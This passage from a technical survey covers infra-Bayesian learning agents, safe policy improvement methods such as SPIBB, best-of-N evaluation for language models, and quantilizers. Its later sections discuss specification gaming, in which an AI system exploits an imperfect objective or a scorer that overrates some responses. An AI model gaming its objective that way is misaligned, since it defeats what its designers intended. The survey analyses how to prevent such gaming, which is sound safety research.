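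The floor of 67 that the agent calculated beforehand holds only if it sticks to black. If it always switches to red, the floor is 33. The choice may seem strange because it depends on a prize the agent can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, b would be zero and the same agent would bet on red.

When each law contains only one distribution and all the mixtures have weights, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. As in Bayesian updating, a law loses influence when the agent observes something improbable under that law. The law "anything may happen" never loses influence, because Murphy could have produced any record.

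### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees the reward. Since the update maps straight lines to straight lines, the program can store only the corners of each set. In a first test on four ordinary two-armed bandits, the agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent when it had a single a-measure and the same starting beliefs.

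In the adversarial bandit, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 can change at every step for unknown reasons. That chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents, but each of those started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen arm 2.

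The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to arm 1, even if arm 1 keeps yielding more reward. If arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per step forever. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chooses it.

An agent can guard against that danger and still learn from its record. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the standard results for bandits in which an adversary sets the rewards. Learning rules that randomise their choices come close to the average reward of the best single arm, whatever the adversary does. Arm 2 averages at least 0.4, so such a rule is guaranteed nearly that much in the long run, and it gets more if arm 1 is consistently better. The agent in the experiment couldn't learn whether arm 1 was better because its only law allowed everything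 in the stated ranges. A second law with some weight, such as "arm 1 gives at least 0.6", would have given it a reason to try arm 1.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly took one box when α was above 0.55. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test involved no Knightian uncertainty. The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

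The most informative experiment is the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000, while a safe world has no such risk. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but keeps "safe" and "risky" in an unweighted mixture. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. A Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

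| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% risky | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
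| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

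The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 9.6 to regret on average, which is the expected loss of 10 from catastrophe minus the extra 0.4 the arm otherwise yields. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 9.6 in risky worlds therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so the agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling that arm 99 times out of 100. Once the agent had learned which arm yielded less, it kept choosing that arm. It hardly ever pulled the other arm, so it never got evidence that the other arm was safe.

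On these figures, an agent that knows which arm gives more reward should avoid it only if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. Even a Bayesian whose prior put that chance at 5%, when it was really 99%, would have chosen the cautious arm. The experiment therefore shows that an unweighted mixture protects against a prior that puts the chance below 4% when it is really above. Whether this protection is worth having depends on how likely such an error is, which the agent cannot take into account.

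### Regret measured against the law

As Aryal and colleagues note, their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world, it would lose about 0.4 a pull for as long as it played. Results that avoid this kind of growth use a less demanding measure of regret. Kosoy compares the agent's reward with the value of the true law, instead of with the best policy for the actual environment:

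regret after N rounds = N × (value of the true law) − (lowest expected total that Murphy can force under that law)

If the true law is "at least 80%", an agent that averages 8 a day has no regret, even if the partner comes every day and Joint would have yielded 10. Kosoy describes this weaker measure as the trade-off for assuming less about the environment.

For laws with a suitable linear structure, she gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √N. The average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√N, so the agent needs about four times as many rounds to halve it. The algorithm belongs to a family that chooses optimistically among the possibilities not yet ruled out. The agent does well if its optimism is justified and quickly finds out if it isn't. This optimism is only about which law holds, and the agent still assumes that Murphy will do the worst that law allows.

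In one of Kosoy's examples, a system sets the traffic lights each day on the roads from a residential area to a beach and a cinema. A third road crosses both roads. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, while their division between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and may change abruptly. An agent can't treat the traffic as a fixed distribution, and standard adversarial methods don't apply because there are infinitely many possible settings and a small change in one may have a large effect. The √N bound still holds, but only relative to the best result that a fixed setting can guarantee under the worst division of trips.

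*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems. It points out that several laws can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret under all of them must do nearly as well as the best guarantee any true law provides. If the partner comes every day, "anything may happen" and "at least 80%" are both true, so the agent's long-run average must approach at least 8. Adding the law "at least 95%" would raise that to 9.5. A richer set of laws can therefore reduce how much the agent loses by being cautious, although it then has more to learn.

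An agent with low regret under the law "anything may happen" also can't average only 2 a day against the alternating partner, because that law's value is 4. If the agent also has the law "the partner comes on every even-numbered day", its average must approach 7, which comes from playing Joint on even days and Solo on odd days.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm predicts outcomes by running an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, so both kinds of error stay small.

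Whether an agent can learn a class of laws depends on how much regret is still possible under laws that the data barely distinguish from its current forecast. If this possible regret shrinks fast enough as the permitted discrepancy between law and forecast shrinks, and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the algorithm learns the class. If the possible regret shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1.

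Appel and Kosoy apply this to robust Markov decision processes that restart after every episode of H steps. The restarts matter because they prevent an early mistake from doing permanent damage. With S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound is roughly H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is tighter over many episodes, though it increases faster with the number of states.

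### What an agent can compute

The 2025 algorithm may take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which an agent can achieve regret of roughly √T in polynomial time, so computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds. In this case, the possible actions and outcomes must each fill a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere. The reward and the laws must be linear, and the constraints must not come too close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball.

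Their agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has found to be possible. It picks an action by its worst-case reward, penalizing Murphy for using outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It repeats that action until the results conflict clearly enough with the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T. Kosoy and Pathak's first version had a regret bound of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve the bound to √T.

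Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes) or giving the set of actions flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy if the agent knows the law, but learning the law is hard. An agent with a short list of actions, such as Solo and Joint, avoids these difficulties because it can use standard methods for adversarial bandits. Large problems will need other special structure or an approximation, and an approximation may not preserve the guarantee.

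### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

A common objection to the whole approach is that the worst case is nearly always absurd. For example, you could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around that. An agent that cannot list all the possibilities also can no more identify the true worst case than the true average.

Kosoy replies that the agent still has a prior over laws. One law might set an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. The law "anything may happen" covers possibilities that the designer failed to list, but the agent's worst-case value under that law is low.

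This answers the objection for an agent with informative laws and enough time to test them, as in the 100-day calculation. It is less convincing for a single important decision, where the choice depends entirely on the prior weights, as it does for a Bayesian. It also doesn't help when designers assign no weights to the possible answers to the crucial question. In the trap bandit, the agent's mixture included both "safe" and "risky", but without weights the agent chose as if the world were risky.

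In 2023 Matolcsi judged the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", although he thought the theory might lead to better ones. One problem he raises is that an agent with low regret earns at least the value of each true law in the long run but need not learn the pattern that the law describes. Suppose the partner comes every fourth day without fail and also on many other days. The law about fourth days is worth 5.5 a day, and an agent might earn that much from the other days without ever noticing the regular ones. Kosoy doesn't see this as a defect, since total reward is what counts.

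Kosoy's answer is reasonable for an agent that needs a guaranteed minimum, but that minimum can be far below what the agent could earn. The bounds published since 2024 show how quickly an agent's average payoff approaches the value of a law, but they don't raise that value. If the partner comes every other day and the agent has only the laws "at least 80%" and "anything may happen", the theory guarantees the agent about 4 a day, while a policy that followed the pattern would earn 7.

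## Safe policy improvement: copying a known policy where data are thin

Robust planners and infra-Bayesian agents derive their floor from a model of the world. Many systems that need a better policy already have one that works, such as a gas turbine's conventional controller or the usual practice of a hospital's doctors. In safe policy improvement, the agent has a fixed set of records from such a policy, the baseline, and cannot run experiments of its own. From these records it must find a new policy π that is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline π_b:

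P( R(π) ≥ R(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

R is a policy's value in the true environment, ζ is the loss the designer will accept, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger loss. The floor is the baseline's value minus ζ, and it holds only if the environment stays as it was when the baseline produced the records.

Suppose the baseline in the daily choice plays Joint on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, and the log records the partner's attendance only for those days. A log of 1,000 days holds about ten trials of Joint. If the partner comes nine days in ten, the baseline earns 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 9, or about 4.05 a day.

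The obvious method, estimating the environment from observed frequencies and picking the best policy for that estimate, is unreliable when the log has few trials of an action. If the log holds a single trial of Joint and the partner came that day, the estimated payoff of Joint is 10 a day. If the partner actually comes one day in ten, an agent that chooses Joint will earn 1 a day on average.

### Testing a candidate policy

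One solution is to let any algorithm propose a policy and then test it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum value and an error rate δ. The probability that their algorithm returns a policy with a value below the minimum is at most δ.

The test has to estimate a new policy's value from records of the baseline. Importance sampling does this by weighting each record by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the baseline. For the candidate "always Joint", each logged Joint day gets a weight of 100 and each Solo day a weight of 0. If nine of the ten trials succeeded, the weighted average over 1,000 days is 9, which is correct. But nine days contribute 1,000 each and the other 991 contribute nothing, so the estimate is very noisy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 39 at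 95% confidence, so the candidate fails the test.

If we assume the estimate is normally distributed, the lower bound is about 4.09 and the candidate just passes. With eight successes instead of nine, it would fail. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that some of these tests rely on this assumption, which is false when there are few records.

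Long tasks make the noise much worse because the weights for successive steps multiply. A record of ten Joint days in a row would have a weight of 100 to the tenth power, and the baseline would almost never produce one.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies this approach to single decisions. Its algorithm proposes a policy that may abstain in some cases, uses the baseline in those cases, and tests the combination on separate data. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the algorithm kept the rate of wrongly approved policies at or below 5%.

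### Robust regret against the baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from an uncertainty set U, as a robust planner does, but take the worst case of the gain over the baseline:

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( R(π, P) − R(π_b, P) ) ]

Each comparison takes place within a single model. Suppose the agent knows that p is at least 0.51, and that an unknown fee of 0 to 3 a day applies to Solo and Joint alike. In every possible model, Joint earns at least 1.1 a day more than the baseline, because the fee reduces both by the same amount. A planner would reject Joint if it instead compared Joint's worst case, 5.1 − 3 = 2.1, with the roughly 4 that the baseline earns when there is no fee. That comparison uses a fee of 3 for Joint and 0 for the baseline, which can't both be true.

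The best policy under this rule improves on the baseline where the model is accurate and follows the baseline elsewhere. Finding this policy is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues offer an approximate algorithm. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the approximation assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the baseline, and that its final safety test failed consistently in their experiments.

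### SPIBB: count, copy, optimise

Laroche and colleagues' own method, known as SPIBB, builds the fallback in directly:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the records.
2. Mark every pair with a count below a threshold N as uncertain.
3. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. Give all the remaining probability to whichever well-observed action has the highest estimated value.
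5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

For example, if the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only C is uncertain, the new policy still chooses C 10% of the time and chooses the better of A and B the other 90%.

In the daily choice with a threshold of 50, Joint still counts as uncertain after ten trials. The agent therefore follows the baseline exactly, playing Joint one day in a hundred and Solo on the rest. It earns 4.05 a day when it could earn 9. If logging continues, the fiftieth trial comes after about 5,000 days, and the agent can then switch to Joint permanently. Over the 4,000 extra days, it forgoes about 20,000.

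The rule depends only on the number of trials, not their outcomes, so a record of nine successes in ten, which was enough for the robust planner, does not affect it. However, if only Joint days reveal anything about the partner, a robust planner that starts with Solo never learns more, while the SPIBB agent keeps collecting evidence as long as the baseline sometimes plays Joint. If the baseline never plays Joint, the SPIBB agent would also play Solo forever.

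A variant lets the agent lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. The safety proof does not cover this variant, although it did better than the original in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. In the daily choice, an agent using the variant would stop choosing Joint if the first ten trials had all failed. The agent then avoids losing 0.04 a day if the partner never comes, but it also ends the trials that could show the failures were bad luck.

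### What the guarantee costs

SPIBB satisfies the condition at the start of this section with

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) ln(2SA2^S / δ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest absolute value that any policy can have. The first term allows for errors in the estimated model. To halve it, the designer must quadruple the threshold. Greater confidence is much cheaper, because δ appears only inside the logarithm.

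Earlier results of this kind required every pair to appear in the data often enough to reach the threshold. That almost never happens, because even in small problems some pairs are usually missing from the data. SPIBB's guarantee holds however patchy the data are, because the agent copies the known policy for the rare pairs.

The formula gives very high thresholds. In the daily choice with one state, suppose γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and the acceptable loss is 1 a day, or 10 in total. If we centre the rewards on zero and leave out the estimated gain, the formula requires about 406,000 trials of Joint, which the baseline would take over 100,000 years to produce.

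A direct calculation shows that a threshold of 50 is enough, so the general formula is loose here. A switch to Joint loses more than 1 a day only if p is below 0.3. In that case, there is less than a 5% chance that 50 trials would contain the 21 or more successes needed to make Joint look better than Solo. The general formula gives a higher threshold because it must cover any environment of the same size and allows for small errors in the model adding up over time in the worst possible way.

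*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in Wet Chicken, a standard test in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The test has 25 positions and five actions. The baseline scores about 30 and the best policy about 43. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with 95% confidence, SPIBB needs a threshold of about two million visits per state-action pair, whereas the threshold that gave the best results in the study was 7.

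### Experiments with small thresholds

In practice, then, designers choose the threshold by trial and error, and the evidence for SPIBB's safety at these settings comes from experiments.

Laroche and colleagues first tested their method on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent moved in its chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The team generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting and looked at the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

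Policies optimised on the estimated model beat the baseline on average but were sometimes disastrous, even with large datasets, because the baseline rarely tried some actions. SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1% of cases, except when the threshold was low and there were only ten recorded journeys. With a threshold of 20, it was safe and came close to the best policy on large datasets.

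A robust planner did worse than plain optimisation. Maximin protects the agent against unfamiliar squares, so the planner learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and its worst-case errors smallest, and never reached the goal. SPIBB avoids this because its fallback is a policy that does reach the goal.

The second test used randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, and baselines that ranged from 10% to 90% of the way between random behaviour and the best policy. With good baselines, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With the poorest baselines, plain optimisation was both safer and better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it copied a nearly random policy.

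### Softer copying and unknown baselines

A fixed threshold treats 49 trials like none and 50 like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for each state:

Σ over a of e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The uncertainty e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the agent can make large changes where it has plenty of data but only small ones elsewhere. With the log of 1,000 days, one of the paper's formulas for e gives 0.94 for Joint and 0.09 for Solo. A budget of 0.1 lets the agent raise Joint from 1% of days to about 11%. It then earns 4.54 a day with a partner who comes nine days in ten. If the partner never comes, it earns 3.57, compared with 3.96 for the baseline. It also gathers evidence about ten times as fast.

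Often nobody knows the baseline policy's exact action probabilities, for instance when the records come from doctors. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action appears in each state. This adds an error term to the guarantee. The term depends on the number of separate recorded episodes, and no choice of threshold can remove it. Without such a term, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an ideal policy had produced it, and claim to match that policy.

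They tested both ideas on a simulated helicopter that gets a higher reward the closer it is to a far corner, and −1 if it flies too fast. They generated 1,000 datasets for each method and dataset size. The table gives the average score and, after the slash, the score that 99% of runs exceeded. The "reward penalty" method subtracts more from an action's reward the rarer the action is in the data.

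| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 / 2.18 | 2.27 / 2.18 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 / −1.00 | 0.25 / −1.00 |
| Reward penalty | 0.37 / −0.99 | 3.16 / 0.23 |
| SPIBB | 2.85 / 1.90 | 3.34 / 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.99 / 2.31 | 3.54 / 2.82 |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 2.29 / 1.43 | 2.97 / 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 2.48 / 1.71 | 3.30 / 2.47 |

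The soft version was better on every measure. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB's worst runs fell below the baseline even when it used the exact baseline, and they did even worse when it used an estimate.

Soft-SPIBB has produced good results, but the proof that Nadjahi and colleagues gave for it does not cover them. The proof assumes that the agent's average uncertainty about the next step is at most a fixed multiple of its uncertainty about the current one, and that this multiple is below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a state has one action, which leads to one of four other states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each of the four has had about 25, so the uncertainty there is twice as high. At γ = 0.9, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.11. In the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues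 had used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout.

The repaired method also requires that, in every state, the new policy's choices look at least as good as the baseline's, judging by the returns that followed each action. This version is provably safe and performed almost as well as the original. But when it was set to guarantee a score of 21.5 in the boat problem, where this test's baseline scored 29.5, the worst 1% of runs still averaged only 32.1 after a million recorded steps. A tighter statistical bound raised that average to 35.4. No run broke its guarantee, although up to 1% were allowed to, which suggests that the guarantees could be tighter still.

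### Pessimism about values

Other methods for learning from fixed records leave the agent free to choose any policy but lower the estimated value of whatever the data cover poorly. This is pessimistic offline reinforcement learning ("offline" means that the agent learns without acting). The reward penalty in the table is a simple example, which Petrik and colleagues proposed and Laroche and colleagues made adjustable:

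adjusted reward = estimated reward − κ / √(number of trials)

With nine successes in ten trials and κ = 10, Joint's adjusted reward is 5.8 and Solo's is 3.7, so the agent plays Joint. With κ = 20, the adjusted rewards are 2.7 and 3.4, so the agent plays Solo every day. The result can be very sensitive to κ. In the grid test, the penalty worked well at 0.003, but at 0.002 the agent behaved like a plain optimiser, and at 0.004 it started to avoid the goal.

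Scholl and colleagues also tried a harsher rule that gives every pair below the threshold the lowest possible value. With a threshold of 50, Joint would get that value, so the agent would always play Solo and the log would never gain another trial of Joint. SPIBB also treats the estimate for Joint as unreliable, but it keeps playing Joint as often as the known policy does.

Penalising uncertain values works much like taking the worst case over an uncertainty set, since a wider margin of error lowers the value. In Scholl and colleagues' two test problems, methods that penalised values did better on average, while methods that restricted the policy mostly did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. This is to be expected, because a penalised agent can leave the baseline entirely if another policy still looks better after the penalty.

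Pessimistic planning can also be too cautious where a count-based rule would not be. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes an action that leads to a "forest" of many good states, each rare in the data. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of the action but only two visits to each state that follows. The action's average return is well established, but a pessimistic planner marks down each of those states because it has so few visits, and therefore rejects the action.

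Sharma and colleagues' algorithm changes the policy only where an action has been tried enough times and its average return is higher than the baseline's. Everywhere else it outputs "defer", and the baseline, such as a doctor, decides. The bounds in their guarantee do not grow with the number of states and actions. The method also produces a short list of changes that a person can check.

### Reducing the need for data

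*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened SPIBB's bound by splitting each transition into a series of two-way branches, so the agent only has to estimate simple probabilities. For the boat problem, the tighter bound would reduce the threshold from about two million to roughly 900,000.

The agent can cut the data it needs even more if it knows which probabilities are the same. Suppose the agent in the daily choice treats the seven days of the week as separate states. Each state needs its own 50 trials of Joint, so collecting them all takes about 35,000 days. If the agent knows that p is the same on every day of the week, it can pool the trials, and the total falls back to 5,000 days. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, built this pooling into SPIBB. They also remove any action whose best possible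 outcome is worse than what the agent can get for certain in the same state, which requires no data.

In simulations with 1,024 datasets per setting, each technique reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100 in some of the problems. But with pooling, a wrong estimate affects many states at once, and in three of the five problems the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. A higher threshold reduced these losses, and all of them stayed within the margin ζ. That margin is still wide, though. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41 points at a threshold of 200 and 19 at a threshold of 1,000.

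These methods all need a list of states to count. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends safe policy improvement to agents that learn their own representation of the environment, which the standard guarantees do not cover. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the amount of data required as substantial.

### An application to language models

Counting does not work for a language model, because almost every prompt and response is new. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, return to testing whole policies. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. The baseline is N = 1, the model's ordinary behaviour. A larger N usually helps at first, but the score measures quality imperfectly, and a large N favours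 responses that the program overrates. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the average score kept rising.

Importance sampling normally requires the probability of each response, which companies that sell access to a model often do not disclose. Schweisthal and colleagues use ranks instead. If a fraction F of the model's responses score below a given one, best-of-N is about N × F^(N−1) times as likely to pick that response as the model is to write it. This ratio is the response's weight. At N = 8, a response better than all others has a weight of 8, and a median one has a weight of 0.06. The agent can estimate F by drawing more samples.

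Their rule then calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each candidate N. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 (a single response) if no bound is above zero. They tested it on small models of two to four billion parameters. For one of these, always using N = 256 often gave worse results than a single response. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy.

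As with "always Joint", the test becomes weak for policies far from the baseline. At N = 256, only about the top 2% of responses have a weight above 1, and in a synthetic test the confidence interval was nearly nine times as wide as at N = 8. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of many logged prompts. Because the rule picks a single N for all prompts, it cannot fall back to the baseline on some prompts and improve on it for others, as SPIBB does from state to state.

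## Quantilizers: limiting how far an agent departs from trusted behaviour

SPIBB and its relatives protect an agent when data is limited, but they assume that the recorded rewards measure what the designer wants, which is often false. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, introduced the quantilizer in 2015 to limit the harm from an incomplete objective. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market but whose objective does not include avoiding a crash. More data on trading profits would not correct that omission.

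A quantilizer needs a stated objective U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution D, which could for instance weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It chooses as follows:

1. Rank the actions by their expected value under U.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until their probabilities under D add up to q. If the last action would exceed q, keep only part of its probability.
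3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

With q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches an optimiser that picks the best action that has any probability under D.

Suppose the base distribution in the daily choice plays Joint 1% of the time and Solo 99%, and the partner comes nine days in ten. At q = 0.1, the top tenth is Joint's 1% plus 9% from Solo, so the agent plays Joint on 10% of days and earns an average of 4.5 a day, half of what it could earn. At q = 0.01, only Joint is left, so the agent always plays it and earns an average of 9 a day.

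### The 1/q bound

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. Step 3 divides the kept probability by q, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the objective leaves out, where c is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × E_D[c]

A 0.1-quantilizer thus causes at most ten times the expected hidden harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer needs to know only an upper bound k on the average hidden harm of trusted behaviour, not which actions are harmful. The floor is then E_Q[U] − k/q.

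The formula also covers actions that the objective overrates. Suppose the agent believes the partner comes nine days in ten, but the partner never comes. The objective then overrates Joint by 9. D plays Joint 1% of the time, so the average error under D is 0.09. At q = 0.1 the floor is 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6, which is what the agent earns by playing Solo on 90% of days. At q = 0.01 the floor is 0.

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher stated value while keeping expected harm within 1/q times that of D for every possible cost function. If a rule picks some action a with probability above D(a)/q, and all the harm comes from that action, the rule causes more than 1/q times the expected harm of D. So the probability of each action can be at most D(a)/q, and an agent does best by giving the top-ranked actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer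 does.

The argument is a form of maximin in which the uncertainty set is every cost function with an average of at most k under D. A designer who knows more about which actions are harmful can do better than a quantilizer.

The theorem does not determine q. In the daily choice, the worst case is that all the hidden harm comes from Joint:

| q | Days on Joint | Stated reward | Limit on hidden harm | Floor if k = 0.02 | Floor if k = 0.1 |
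|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.05 | k | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.5 | 10k | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9 | 100k | 7 | −1 |

The best choice switches at k = 0.05, where the hidden harm of each Joint day could reach 5 and cancel its advantage over Solo. Below that value, q = 0.01 has the highest floor, and above it the agent should just imitate trusted behaviour. With more than two actions, the best q can lie in between. A designer would rarely know the average hidden harm of trusted behaviour this precisely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

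### Where the guarantee fails

The strength of the bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the ten best-looking apples, so its chance of getting the rotten one is 10% instead of 0.1%. Records of human behaviour contain fraud and fatal mistakes, and some of these score well on a simple objective. *Embedded Agency* also warns that a designer who keeps tightening the selection may see performance improve right up to a sudden failure.

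Actions drawn from some base distributions do great harm and great good in roughly equal amounts. If the hidden harms and hidden benefits of ordinary actions both average 100, they cancel out under imitation, but a 0.1-quantilizer could multiply the harms by ten and lose all the benefits. MIRI lists this and repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply. Suppose the base distribution is a daily coin toss between Solo and Joint, and the agent quantilizes each day with q = 0.5, so it plays Joint every day. Ten Joint days in a row, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance under the base distribution, are now certain. If harm adds up from day to day, the expected total at most doubles. But if only an unbroken ten-day run does damage, for example because nobody has time for maintenance, the expected harm is 1,024 times as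 high.

An agent can avoid this by applying the cap to whole plans. If it ranks all possible ten-day plans and samples from the better half, the unbroken run is at most twice as likely as under the coin toss. The agent then plays Joint on an average of 6.2 days out of ten and earns 7.1 a day, compared with 6.5 for the coin toss and 9 for the daily quantilizer. Much of the daily quantilizer's gain therefore came from making some sequences more than twice as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds the best quantilizing policy for a Markov decision process in polynomial time, so computation is not the main obstacle.

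Good actions may also be too rare under D for a quantilizer to choose them often. If D plays Joint once in a million days, a 0.1-quantilizer plays it once in 100,000. To play it every day, the agent needs q = 0.000001, and the limit on hidden harm is then a million times the hidden harm under D. If D never plays Joint, neither does the quantilizer. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise points out that drawing many responses from a language model helps only if the model already gives good ones a non-negligible probability.

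### When imitation or optimisation does better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has the best guarantee. "Specification gaming" means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. He splits the true value of an action into the stated part U and a hidden part I, and assumes that the average of I over human demonstrations is at least −k. The answer depends on how large the hidden part can be:

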